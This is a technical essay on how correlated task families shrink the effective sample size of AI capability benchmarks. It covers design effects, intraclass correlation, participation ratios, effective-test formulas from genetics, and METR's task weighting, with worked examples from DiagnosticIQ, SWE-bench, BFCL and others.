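Suppose that in the invented suite of 8 families of 5 tasks, the tasks in a family share the step of finding the flaw, but getting the exploit to work is a separate step for each task. If a model finds the flaw in half the families and then gets the exploit to work 90% of the time, its expected score is 45% and ρ is 0.82. On the same tasks, a model that finds the flaw in 90% of families but then gets the exploit to work only half the time also has an expected score of 45%, but ρ is 0.09.

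This would explain why the evidence looks inconsistent. The originals in Evolve-CTF all had exploits that models could find, so c was close to 1 and sharing an exploit could produce little correlation. Most of the models tested on BigCodeBench can probably use pandas, so requiring it adds little correlation between two tasks. But GPT-6 Astra failed all ten instances of the dishwashing template, which suggests that it couldn't do something they all required. The same two tasks can therefore be strongly correlated for a weak model and almost independent for a better one that can reliably do the shared step.

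When c is very small, meaning the model fails the shared step in nearly every family, the formula reduces to ρ ≈ s, the success rate the model would have once past that step. For near-duplicates this rate is close to 1. Resemblance between tasks therefore lowers the effective number of independent tasks most when a model fails everything. A table containing only failures can't reveal this effect, because it doesn't show how the model would perform after the shared step.

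Tasks that look unrelated can also fail for the same reason. In Wei and colleagues' household tests, 30% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs ended because the model stopped too early, and the rest because it used up its allowed actions. A tendency to stop early could cause failures in both cleaning and cooking tasks, and grouping tasks by content would not account for that.

A tester can learn more from where each run failed. If a model failed five password-checker tasks because it never opened the script, the five failures are close to one piece of evidence. They are nearly five separate pieces if the model found the candidate passwords every time and then made five unrelated mistakes.

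## If the families are known, how many independent tasks is a suite worth?

A tester who knows which tasks are siblings and how strongly their results agree can calculate the effective number of independent tasks for the average score. The calculation needs only the rule that the variance of a sum equals the sum of the terms' variances plus twice the sum of the covariances of all distinct pairs.

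Suppose a suite has n tasks in families of m. Let v be the variance of a single result, which is p(1 − p) for a task that a model passes with probability p. Results from different families have a covariance of zero, and results on two siblings have a covariance of ρv. Each task has m − 1 siblings, so the sum of all n results has a variance of nv + n(m − 1)ρv. Dividing the sum by n makes it an average and divides the variance by n²:

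variance of the average = (v / n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first factor is the variance that n independent tasks would give. The second is the design effect, a term from survey statistics. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number for the average:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

In the invented suite of 8 families of 5, a ρ of 0.5 gives a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 40 tasks are worth 13.3 independent ones. If a model solves half of them, the 95% interval around its score is about ±27 percentage points, compared with ±15 for 40 independent tasks.

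The effective number, 13.3, is larger than the number of families because a sibling still adds some information when ρ is below 1. But as m grows, the effective number approaches the number of families divided by ρ, which is 16 here, so even a thousand variants of each template would be worth fewer than 16 independent tasks.

The same formula applies to repeated runs if each task is treated as a family and its runs as siblings. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran a version of GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the 53 easiest questions in GAIA, a test for AI assistants. The correlation between runs of the same question was 0.774. That makes the design effect about 50, so the 3,392 runs are worth about 68 independent results. The paper's first error formula divides by the total number of runs, which would make the standard error seven times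 too small here. A later formula avoids this by separating the variance between questions from the variance between runs.

### Families of different sizes

When families differ in size, the average size understates the problem. In a family of 19, there are 19 tasks that each have 18 siblings, so large families contribute far more covariance than small ones. The correct replacement for m is the average size of family from a task's point of view:

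m* = (sum of the squared family sizes) / n.

Suppose the invented suite still has 40 tasks in 8 families, but one family has 19 tasks and the other seven have 3 each. The average size is still 5, but m* is 10.6. At ρ = 0.5 the design effect rises to 5.8, and the suite is worth 6.9 independent tasks, about half as many as before. At ρ = 1 it is worth only 3.8. The number of families, 8, is therefore too optimistic as a worst case, because a plain average over tasks gives one family almost half the weight.

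SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks unevenly from 12 codebases. The average is 42 tasks per codebase, but Django supplies nearly half of the total, which by itself raises m* to about 100. Even with a correlation of 0.05 between tasks from the same codebase, the suite would be worth fewer than 90 independent tasks.

### Estimating ρ from results

Statisticians call ρ the intraclass correlation and estimate it by comparing how much results vary between families with how much they vary within them. Suppose a model solves 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0 tasks in the eight families of five, or half of the 40 tasks overall.

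For each family, the tester sums the squared differences between each result and the family's success rate. Families with five passes or none contribute 0, the family with four passes contributes 0.8, and the three families with two passes contribute 1.2 each. The total is 4.4, and dividing it by 32 (four for each of the eight families) gives a within-family variance of 0.1375.

The eight success rates themselves (1, 1, 0.8, 0.4 and so on) have a variance of 0.16. Some of that is chance, because each rate comes from only five results and would vary a little even if all the families were equally hard. The chance part is 0.1375 / 5 = 0.0275, which leaves 0.1325 for real differences between families. So

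ρ = 0.1325 / (0.1325 + 0.1375) = 0.49.

Subtracting the chance part matters when families are small. Mustahsan and colleagues omit this step from their formula for the variance between questions. With 64 runs per question, the omission is harmless because it would give a ρ of only about 0.015 when the true value is zero. With families of five tasks, it would give 0.17, and a tester would correct for dependence that doesn't exist.

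Eight families are too few to estimate ρ well. For the results above, the standard 95% interval, which assumes normally distributed data and so is only approximate for passes and failures, runs from 0.19 to 0.83. The effective number could then be anything from 23 down to 9. The approximate standard error of ρ shows where the trouble comes from. With k families of size m, it is the square root of

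2(1 − ρ)²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)² / (m(m − 1)(k − 1)).

When ρ is 0.5, estimating it from eight families of five gives a standard error of 0.18. Adding more siblings to each family would lower that only to 0.13, even if the families were infinitely large. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend aiming for a standard error of 0.03 when measuring the correlation between runs. Reaching that for the correlation between siblings would take about 250 families of five.

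Testing more models doesn't solve this either. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in their measurements of different models were highly correlated, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's result. Similarly, testing 30 models on eight templates gives 30 estimates of ρ that all depend on the same eight templates. A model that fails every task gives no estimate, because there is no variance to divide.

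### The 118 rules of DiagnosticIQ

*DiagnosticIQ* reports an estimate of ρ and enough other figures to check it, which makes it a useful test of the method. Engineers wrote 118 rules that link sensor readings on equipment such as chillers and boilers to likely faults and repairs. A program then worked out every combination of conditions that would trigger each rule. For example, a rule that requires C and either A or B yields two scenarios, A with C and B with C. The program combined each scenario with several sets of answer options, so sibling tasks cover the same few repairs in nearly the same circumstances.

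The abstract of *DiagnosticIQ* gives 6,690 questions, but the analysis of ρ covers only the 5,180 that ask which answer fits the conditions, about 44 per rule. It leaves out the 1,510 that ask which answer doesn't fit. Across 30 models, the paper reports a ρ between 0.872 and 0.914, a design effect of about 40, and an effective number between 127 and 133. For a model with 75% accuracy, the interval widens from ±1.2 percentage points to ±7.5.

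These figures follow from the formula if the 5,180 questions come from 116 rules, the number used in the paper's rule-level significance test. Using all 6,690 questions would raise the design effect to about 51 but leave the effective number near 130. The effective number is already close to its ceiling, the number of rules divided by ρ, because the families are so large.

The arithmetic is sound, but the ρ it uses is almost certainly too high. If two answers on the same rule correlated at 0.9, a model with 75% accuracy would get nearly every rule either entirely right or entirely wrong, and its accuracy on individual rules would have a standard deviation of about 0.41. *DiagnosticIQ* reports an average standard deviation of 0.222. Only 7.3% of rule-model pairs have an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%.

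The likely cause is a mix-up between two kinds of correlation. *DiagnosticIQ* calculates that chance alone would give a model's accuracies on different rules a standard deviation of about 0.07. Comparing the observed variance with that one gives

0.222² / (0.222² + 0.07²) = 0.91,

which falls within the reported range. But this ratio measures how reliably 44 questions establish a model's accuracy on a rule. The design effect requires the correlation between two single answers, which is much lower.

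That correlation can be recovered from other figures in the paper. *DiagnosticIQ* also calculates intervals by treating each rule's accuracy as one observation, which requires no estimate of ρ. These intervals average ±4.14 points, compared with ±1.28 when every question counts as independent. Squaring the ratio of 3.2 gives a design effect of about 10.5. The implied ρ is 0.22, and the questions are worth about 500 independent ones, nearly four times the published number. An interval calculated with the right ρ should roughly match the rule-level one, although *DiagnosticIQ* describes its ±7.5 interval as a looser bound.

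The figure of 500 is for an average that weights every rule equally. A plain average over questions is worth less because the rules differ greatly in size. The 20% of rules with the most correct answers account for about half of every model's correct answers. This would be impossible for the more accurate models if every rule had the same number of questions. If that 20% also contains half of the questions, m* is about 68 and the plain average is worth about 330.

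Having many questions from the same rule inflates the variance of the difference between two models' scores less than the variance of a single score, because whatever makes a rule equally hard for both models cancels out. In a comparison of the two best models, the t statistic (the gap divided by its standard error) was 1.43 (p = 0.15) when questions counted as independent and 0.66 (p = 0.51) when each rule counted once, so the leader's advantage was not statistically significant in either calculation. If the gap was about the same in both, the design effect for the difference was a little under 5, half the design effect for a single score.

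### How METR weights families without knowing ρ

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. The families in its suite have 1 to 20 tasks each, according to a March 2026 METR research note. When METR fits a model's horizon, it weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, rather than estimating ρ to correct for the families. A family of 20 therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as a family of one. It would count 20 times as much if all tasks had equal weight, and equally if all families had equal weight.

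Kwa and colleagues introduced the weights to reduce the influence of large families. For a plain average, it is possible to work out when they are the best choice. The combination with the smallest variance weights each family's average by the inverse of its variance. That variance is (v / m)(1 + (m − 1)ρ), so each task in the family should have a weight of 1 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), compared with 1 for a task without siblings. This equals 1/√m only if 1 + (m − 1)ρ = √m, which gives

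ρ = 1 / (1 + √m).

The required ρ is 0.41 for pairs of tasks, 0.31 for families of 5 and 0.18 for families of 20. The square-root weights would be exactly right for the whole suite only if siblings in larger families were less alike, with ρ falling as these figures do.

They are still a good compromise. The table shows how many independent tasks the uneven version of the invented suite (one family of 19 tasks and seven of 3) is worth under each weighting.

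| ρ | Equal weight per task | Square-root weights | Equal weight per family | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 34 | 27 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 24 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 8 | 8 |

Weighting every task equally loses over half of the suite's potential value if ρ is 1, and weighting every family equally loses a third if ρ is 0. The square-root weights never lose more than about 15%, so they are a sensible choice when nobody has measured the suite's ρ.

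Weights also change what the average measures. Nguyen and Fithian point out that weighting tasks equally estimates performance on a random task, while weighting families equally estimates performance on a random family. The square-root weights fall between the two. If the large families are easier than the small ones, the three averages will differ no matter how much data the tester collects.

METR found that removing the weights changed time horizons by less than 10%, which is small compared with confidence intervals that often extend by a factor of two in both directions. One reason may be that METR's fit already accounts for how long each task takes a human. A model may succeed or fail together on tasks of similar length from the same family largely because of that length, and only the correlation that remains after accounting for length would affect the fit.

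According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, version 1.1 of the suite, which has the 228 tasks, follows the original methodology. This does not show whether the weights also apply to METR's newer evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Resampling and leaving out whole families

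METR's confidence intervals don't require a value for ρ either, because they come from resampling whole families, as in the original paper. METR recalculates the weights for each resampled suite. The method needs a reasonable number of families. With only eight families, a typical resampled suite would contain about five different ones. METR has about 80 families and considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results.

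METR also uses families when deciding which curve best describes how success falls as tasks get longer. In its leave-one-family-out test, METR removes all of a model's results on one family, fits the curve to the rest, and checks how well the curve predicts the missing results. It repeats this for every family and model. Removing one task at a time would leave the rest of its family in the data, and a very flexible curve could follow those tasks closely enough to predict the missing one.

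The curve that predicted best in this test assumes that success falls off equally steeply for every model, whereas METR's standard curve estimates a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian used this simpler curve as their baseline and compared two alternatives with it, holding out about a fifth of the 79 families at a time. Both alternatives predicted better than it did on all 12 of their measures, which included versions with equal weight per task, equal weight per family and square-root weights.

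One alternative is their model in which tasks in the same family share part of their difficulty, so it needs no square-root weights when fitting the curve. The size of the shared part can depend on how long the family's tasks take a human. The model also estimates the correlation between an AI model's repeated runs of the same task, which was considerable. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

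## If the families are unknown, can results across models supply the number?

The methods so far need a list of families. A tester without one can instead compare which models pass each task. If every model either passes both of two tasks or fails both, running both reveals no more about those models than running one.

Estimating the number this way requires results from many models, arranged in an outcome matrix with tasks as rows and models as columns. The method uses differences between models, so it still works when the model under test has failed every task and ρ can't be estimated from its results alone.

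### A small matrix by hand

Suppose eight models, A to H, attempt four tasks, and 1 stands for a pass.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Task 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The tester first centres each task by subtracting its average result across models. Half the models pass each task here, so a pass becomes +0.5 and a failure −0.5. Centring removes differences in difficulty, which would otherwise look like differences between models. In *BenchScope*, the effective number of axes for BigCodeBench is 28.9 when Sha and Zhao centre each task, but 4.4 when they subtract each model's average instead, probably because most of the remaining variation then comes from differences in task difficulty.

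The next step is to find the correlation between each pair of tasks. Tasks 1 and 2 have the same result for six models and opposite results for D and E. Multiplying the centred results gives +0.25 for each agreement and −0.25 for each disagreement, and the average over eight models is 0.125. Dividing by the variance of a single task, 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.5. Tasks 3 and 4 also correlate at 0.5. Every other pair agrees on four models and disagrees on four, so its correlation is 0. The full set of correlations forms a matrix:

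| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Task 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how far the models spread out in different directions. Each model can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per task, after rescaling every task's scores to a variance of 1. The first axis runs in the direction along which the points vary most. Each later axis runs in the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier axes, until there are as many axes as tasks. An axis's eigenvalue is the variance of the points along it.

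Results on tasks 1 and 2 tend to rise and fall together, so the variance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 along the direction in which both rise, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 along the direction in which one rises while the other falls. Tasks 3 and 4 behave the same way, so the four eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. They add up to 4 because each task contributes a variance of 1.

The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues, written λ, into a single number:

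(Σλ)² / Σλ² = 4² / (1.5² + 1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 16 / 5 = 3.2.

If tasks 1 and 2 were exact duplicates, and so were tasks 3 and 4, the eigenvalues would be 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the ratio would be 2. Four uncorrelated tasks would give a ratio of 4. The ratio is an exact count only when some axes are equally strong and the rest have no variance. Otherwise it is the number of equal axes that would produce the same ratio, so a ratio of 3.2 does not mean that the models differ in slightly more than three skills.

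A task that every model passes, or every model fails, is a row of zeros after centring, so it has no correlation with any other task and the tester has to drop it. Tasks that only a few models pass stay in, but their weight depends on the version of the method. Sha and Zhao do not rescale the tasks, so a task that 2% of models pass has about a thirteenth of the variance of one that half of them pass. Their numbers therefore mostly reflect tasks of middling difficulty, whereas in a suite meant to detect a dangerous capability, the most interesting tasks may be those that almost no model can do.

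### Two formulas that differ by a square

The effective number for the average also follows from the correlation matrix. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the entries in the covariance matrix. If every task has the same variance, the average of n tasks therefore has the same variance as the average of

n² / (sum of all correlations)

independent tasks, counting each task's correlation of 1 with itself. For the participation ratio, two facts about eigenvalues are enough. They add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal, which is n, and their squares add up to the sum of all its squared entries. The participation ratio is therefore

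n² / (sum of all squared correlations).

The participation ratio differs from the estimate based on average correlation only in that it squares the correlations. In the small matrix, the correlations sum to 6 and their squares sum to 5, so the effective number of tasks is 2.7 using the average correlation and 3.2 using the participation ratio.

When every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, the matrix contains n ones and n(n − 1) entries equal to ρ. Cancelling an n gives

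effective number for the average = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

effective number of axes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

The formula for the average is the design-effect formula with the whole suite treated as one family. For 100 tasks with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between every pair, it gives 100 / 30.7 = 3.3, while the participation ratio is 100 / 9.91 = 10.1. A thousand such tasks would give 3.3 and 11.0, because the two results cannot exceed 1/ρ and 1/ρ², respectively.

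The eigenvalues explain the gap. The axis along which all 100 tasks rise together has an eigenvalue of 30.7, and the other 99 axes have 0.7 each. A model's average score depends only on its position along the first axis, so the effective number for the average is 100 / 30.7. The participation ratio is larger because it also partly counts the other axes, which capture how two models with the same average can pass different tasks.

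Climate scientists met the same problem decades ago. Nearby weather stations record similar values, so a thousand stations provide fewer than a thousand independent readings. Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999), in *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field*, trace the approach based on the variance of an average to studies of turbulence by Taylor in 1921 and Keller in 1935. They considered it poorly suited to wave-like weather patterns, where one region is high when another is low. If the readings at two stations always change by equal and opposite amounts, their average is constant, and the formula for the average would count them as infinitely many independent stations. The participation ratio counts the pair as one because it squares the correlations, which removes their sign.

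Bretherton and colleagues credit the participation ratio in this field to Bagrov and TerMegreditchian, who both published in 1969, and derive it by matching two distributions. Let E be the sum of the squared deviations from normal at every station at one moment. Over time, E has an average of Σλ and, if the data are normally distributed, a variance of 2Σλ². For K independent stations with equal variance a, the average is Ka and the variance is 2Ka², so twice the squared average divided by the variance is K. The same calculation on the real stations gives the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ². It is the number of independent stations with equal variance whose total squared deviation would vary as much as E does, relative to its average.

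That makes it suitable for comparing whole patterns. Bretherton and colleagues use it to test whether two weather maps are significantly similar. The equivalent test for a capability suite would be whether two models fail the same tasks more often than chance predicts. This number should not be used for the error bar on an average score, because using 10.1 instead of 3.3 would make the interval too narrow by a factor of about 1.8.

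The derivation also doesn't fully apply to passes and failures, because they are far from normally distributed. In the small matrix, every squared deviation is 0.25, so E equals 1 for all eight models. Because E doesn't vary, matching its variance directly would give an infinite number of tasks. The eigenvalue formula can still be used on such data, but only to summarize how evenly the variance is spread.

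Another rule from climate data fails for a suite dominated by one axis. Bretherton and colleagues show that when eigenvalues shrink gradually by a constant factor, the leading axes up to the effective number contain about 86% of the variance. The 100 tasks above have an effective number of 10, but their ten largest axes contain only 37% of the variance, so an effective number of 10 doesn't mean that ten axes describe the models well.

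Both formulas use correlations across models, which partly reflect general ability rather than content the tasks share. So 3.3 is not yet the sample size for one model's score.

### The effective number of tests in genetics

Geneticists also need an effective number, because they may test a million DNA variants for a link with a disease, and each test can raise a false alarm. Clinical trials have the same problem on a smaller scale. Bishop calculates in *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies* that a trial measuring six independent outcomes of a useless treatment, each at the usual 5% threshold, has a 26.5% chance of at least one false alarm. The common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. This is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated, so statisticians have looked for a smaller number to divide by.

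*The poolr Package for Combining Independent and Dependent p Values* (Viechtbauer and Cinar, 2022) describes several formulas for this effective number of tests, all based on the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The table shows their results for the 100 tasks correlated at 0.3 and for the invented suite of 8 families of 5 tasks, where siblings are correlated at 0.5 and other pairs are uncorrelated.

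| Estimator | Formula | 100 tasks, every pair at 0.3 | 8 families of 5, siblings at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number for the average | n² / Σr | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 10.1 | 20 |
| Li and Ji (2005) | Fractional part of each λ, plus 1 for each λ of at least 1 | 71 | 24 |
| Galwey (2009) | (Σ√λ)² / Σλ | 78 | 33 |
| Cheverud (2001), Nyholt (2004) | 1 + (n − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/n) | 91 | 39 |
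| Gao and colleagues (2008) | Number of axes needed to exceed 99.5% of the variance | 100 | 40 |

For the 100 tasks, Galwey's formula gives an effective number of 78. It adds √30.7 (5.5) to 99 × √0.7 (82.8), squares the total of 88.4 and divides by 100. Nyholt's formula uses the variance of the eigenvalues, which is 9.0, and gives 1 + 99 × (1 − 9.0/100), or 91. The formula of Gao and colleagues gives 100, because even the smallest axis is needed to explain more than 99.5% of the variance.

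Most of the spread comes from how each formula weights one large eigenvalue among many small ones. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so the largest contributes 942 of the total of 991 and the other 99 contribute little. Galwey's formula takes their square roots, so the largest contributes only 5.5 of the total of 88.4.

Viechtbauer and Cinar point out that the genetics formulas agree at the extremes, giving the number of tests if none are correlated and 1 if all are perfectly correlated. (Gao and colleagues' formula is a partial exception, since it can fall slightly short of the number of tests even when all are independent.) But the formula for the average and the participation ratio also meet these conditions, so meeting them is little evidence of which formula is right in between. For example, in Bishop's table for six outcomes, Nyholt's formula gives 2.8 at a correlation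 of 0.8, while the participation ratio would be 1.4 and the effective number for the average 1.2.

For false alarms, the effective number of tests can be calculated directly in the example with 100 tests. Suppose the test statistics are normally distributed with every pair correlated at 0.3, and the tester counts only large positive values. With the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0005 per test, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 3.7%, the same as for 76 independent tests. Galwey's 78 is very close, and 10.1 would be far too low. With a threshold of 5% per test, however, the same 100 tests are equivalent to only about 27 independent ones. The number depends on how rare the event is, so no formula that uses only the eigenvalues can be right for every threshold. The same limit applies when estimating a model's chance of passing at least one task, because the effective number of tasks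 depends on how rarely the model passes each one.

Li and Ji's formula has a different flaw, which is that a small change in correlation can change its result sharply. In the invented suite, the eight large eigenvalues are exactly 3.0, so their fractional parts are zero and each counts as 1. Lowering the correlation between siblings from 0.5 to 0.49 reduces these eigenvalues to 2.96, and each then counts as 1.96. The effective number rises from 24 to 32. *Estimate the Effective Number of Tests*, the documentation for Viechtbauer and Cinar's poolr software, describes a single setting that selects among four of these methods, so a user can raise the estimate from 71 to 100 on the same matrix by changing one word.

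### A survey of 22 benchmarks

Sha and Zhao calculated the participation ratio for 22 benchmarks. They used published results for individual tasks where available, mostly passes and failures. The table shows the main benchmarks with large matrices. Its last column is a check on the ratios, based on the share of variance on the largest axis.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Effective number of axes | Share of largest axis | Highest number that share allows |
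|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 153 | 28.9 | 16.5% | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 134 | 7.9 | 34.4% | 8.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 | 47 | 6.8 | 36.4% | 7.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 | 52 | 6.2 | 37.0% | 7.3 |
| LiveBench | 494 | 195 | 5.9 | 33.5% | 8.9 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 299 | 84 | 3.7 | 51.5% | 3.8 |
| BFCL | 1,000 | 109 | 1.5 | 81.0% | 1.5 |

The check works because the participation ratio equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of variance, so it cannot exceed 1 divided by the square of the largest share. *BenchScope* gives two figures for the share of SWE-bench Verified's largest axis, 34.4% in its survey and 50.5% in a later discussion of what the axes mean. A share of 50.5% would limit the effective number to 3.9, so only 34.4% is compatible with the reported 7.9.

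The ceilings are close to the actual values for most of these benchmarks, so the participation ratio mostly measures how much one axis dominates. For SWE-bench Verified, that axis is overall ability, since a model's position on it correlates at 0.999 with the share of tasks it solves. The other axes are much weaker. Given the reported figures, the eight largest axes together can account for at most about 60% of the variance, so a participation ratio of 7.9 does not mean that the benchmark measures eight separate programming skills.

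The axes also don't match the families that the suite's construction would suggest, which for SWE-bench Verified are most obviously its codebases. Sha and Zhao find that the second axis separates agents from before 2025 from later ones, and the third separates open-weight models from those available only through a company's interface. A contrast between Django and the documentation tool Sphinx appears only on the fourth axis, which accounts for about 1% of the variance. That share is only a rough guide, because it comes from the same discussion as the doubtful 50.5%. Codebases may still matter for a single model's error bar, but they explain little of how these agents differ.

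Comparing rows of the table requires care because the benchmarks differ in size and in the models tested. Sha and Zhao therefore drew random samples of 300 tasks and 50 models from several benchmarks. The value fell to 19.7 for BigCodeBench and 7.5 for SWE-bench Verified, and stayed at 1.5 for BFCL, so their order did not change. Sha and Zhao treat the absolute values as upper bounds for screening, not as counts of skills.

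Seven other benchmarks in the survey had only three to seven rows, because Sha and Zhao used scores for categories or difficulty levels instead of individual tasks. GAIA's effective number of 1.2, for example, comes from its three difficulty levels, so it could not have exceeded 3. It shows that models that do well at one level tend to do well at the others, but it doesn't measure duplication among GAIA's questions.

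### Recovering families from patterns of passes and failures

Unlike a participation ratio, clustering identifies which tasks belong together, by grouping those whose results are most alike. The tester turns each correlation r into a distance, usually 1 − r, so that tasks with identical patterns are at distance 0 and uncorrelated tasks are at distance 1. A program then joins the two closest tasks into a group and keeps joining the next closest pair of tasks or groups until everything is in one group. In the common version called average linkage, the distance between two groups is the average distance between their members.

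In the small matrix, tasks 1 and 2 join at a distance of 0.5, as do tasks 3 and 4, and the two pairs join at a distance of 1. A tester who stops anywhere between 0.5 and 1 recovers two families of two without knowing what the tasks contain. Real data seldom have such a clear gap, so the number of groups usually depends on where the tester stops.

Sha and Zhao clustered the 20 categories of BFCL, the function-calling test, by their scores across 109 models, and found seven groups. The largest contains six categories that require a model to choose or combine several functions. Another contains five types of multi-turn conversation. The two web-search categories correlate at 0.91 and form a group, and simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript form another. Three categories remain on their own, including one that tests whether a model recognises that no available function is relevant. (The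 listed group sizes add up to 19, so one category is unaccounted for.)

The benchmark's seven groups and its effective number of 1.5 don't conflict. Clustering separates categories that are less alike, but the resulting groups can still be strongly correlated. The participation ratio takes those correlations into account. It was also calculated from the 1,000 individual tasks, whereas the clustering used category scores. Seven therefore describes how the categories group together, and using it as a sample size would wrongly treat the groups as independent.

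Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, clustered whole benchmarks in the same way, using the scores of 51 models on 12 tests of skills useful to robots, such as judging where objects are. Two pairs of tests had correlations above 0.8. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench both require a model to point to a location in an image, so the clustering recovered a family that anyone reading the tests would recognise. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench both contain questions about the positions of objects in a single picture. But ERQA, which tests reasoning from a robot's point of view, correlated most strongly with RealWorldQA, a test of everyday photographs that Navasardyan and Davtyan had placed in a different category.

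Hidden families of this kind can affect rankings. When Navasardyan and Davtyan replaced each of the two pairs with its average, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. The ten remaining scores still amounted to far fewer than ten independent ones. The average correlation between the original 12 tests was 0.487, which would correspond to about 3.3 axes if all the correlations were equal. Unequal correlations with the same average give a lower participation ratio.

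Comparing tasks in pairs can also miss overlap that involves several tasks at once. Navasardyan and Davtyan predicted each test's scores from the other eleven, leaving out one model at a time. Their predictions explained 71% of the variance in ERQA, almost as much as for the two pointing tests, although no single test correlated with ERQA above 0.8. A task might show the same pattern if its steps all appear elsewhere in a suite but never together in one other task.

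Models should pass or fail sibling tasks together, so 1 − r is a better distance for finding families than the 1 − |r| that Sha and Zhao used. Their distance ignores the sign of the correlation, so two tasks that models pass in opposite patterns count as close. That is reasonable for detecting relationships of any kind. The difference can matter in practice, because one BFCL category had negative correlations with most of the others.

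Differences in difficulty cause a larger problem. Suppose half of all models pass an easy password checker, and only a tenth pass a harder one from the same template. Even if every model that passes the hard one also passes the easy one, the correlation between them is only

(0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1) / (√0.25 × √0.09) = 0.33.

Clustering could therefore split the family and group the hard password checker with hard tasks from other families. This is especially likely for a graded series such as PW Crack. Statisticians can instead use the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each of two tasks as a pass mark on an underlying continuous ability and estimates how strongly the two abilities correlate. It would be close to 1 for the two password checkers. Sha and Zhao report that this correction roughly halves their effective numbers, to about 4 for SWE-bench Verified and 16 for BigCodeBench.

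A tester who uses the clusters as families in the formulas for known families should not measure ρ on the results that produced the clusters. The program grouped those tasks because their results agreed, and some of that agreement is coincidence, so ρ would come out too high. Finding the clusters with half of the models and measuring ρ on the other half reduces the problem, provided no model in one half is closely related to a model in the other.

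The tester should also compare the reference solutions of tasks in the same cluster. Sha and Zhao caution that two tasks with similar results may test one capability, or two capabilities that current models happen to have together. A cipher challenge and a web challenge will fall in the same cluster if all the strong models pass both and all the weak ones fail both, even though their solutions have nothing in common.

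## How much of the correlation is general ability rather than shared content?

Suppose half of all models solve any task with probability 0.1 and the other half solve any task with probability 0.9. The tasks share no content, and a model's result on one never affects its result on another. Results on any two tasks are still strongly correlated across models, because a model that passes one is probably in the strong half and will probably pass the other. The success probabilities lie 0.4 on either side of their mean, so their variance is 0.16, which is also the covariance between results on two tasks. Dividing by the variance of a single result, 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.64.

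For 100 such tasks, the effective number for the average is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.64) = 1.6, and the participation ratio is 2.4. But a tester should count all 100 tasks when estimating how precisely the suite measures one model. A strong model's score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and using 1.6 in place of 100 would inflate it to 24. The 1.6 is the right number for describing how much scores vary between randomly chosen models, which is a lot here because half the scores are near 10% and half are near 90%.

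A correlation this large makes real families hard to detect. Suppose the same two kinds of model attempt the invented suite of 8 families of 5, and siblings correlate at 0.5 among models of equal strength. Ability explains 64% of the variance of each result, so the correlation between siblings across all models is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82. The effective number for the average, calculated across models, is 1.50, compared with 1.54 without any families. For a single model, the families reduce the effective number from 40 to 13.3.

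*Psychometric network models from time-series and panel data* describes the same difficulty with surveys of people. If each person answers only once, the covariance between two answers mixes lasting differences between people with changes within each person, and the two can't be separated. In a capability suite, however, each model attempts many tasks, so a tester can estimate each model's ability and remove its effect.

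### Taking ability out

The usual tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models long used for school tests. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that

probability of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The slope a determines how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With a slope of 1, an AI model with θ = 0 passes an easy task (b = −1) 73% of the time and a hard one (b = 2) 12% of the time. For an AI model with θ = 2, the figures are 95% and 50%. The Rasch model, the simplest version, gives every question the same slope. A more elaborate version adds a minimum chance of success from guessing, which matters for multiple-choice questions but hardly matters for capture-the-flag tasks.

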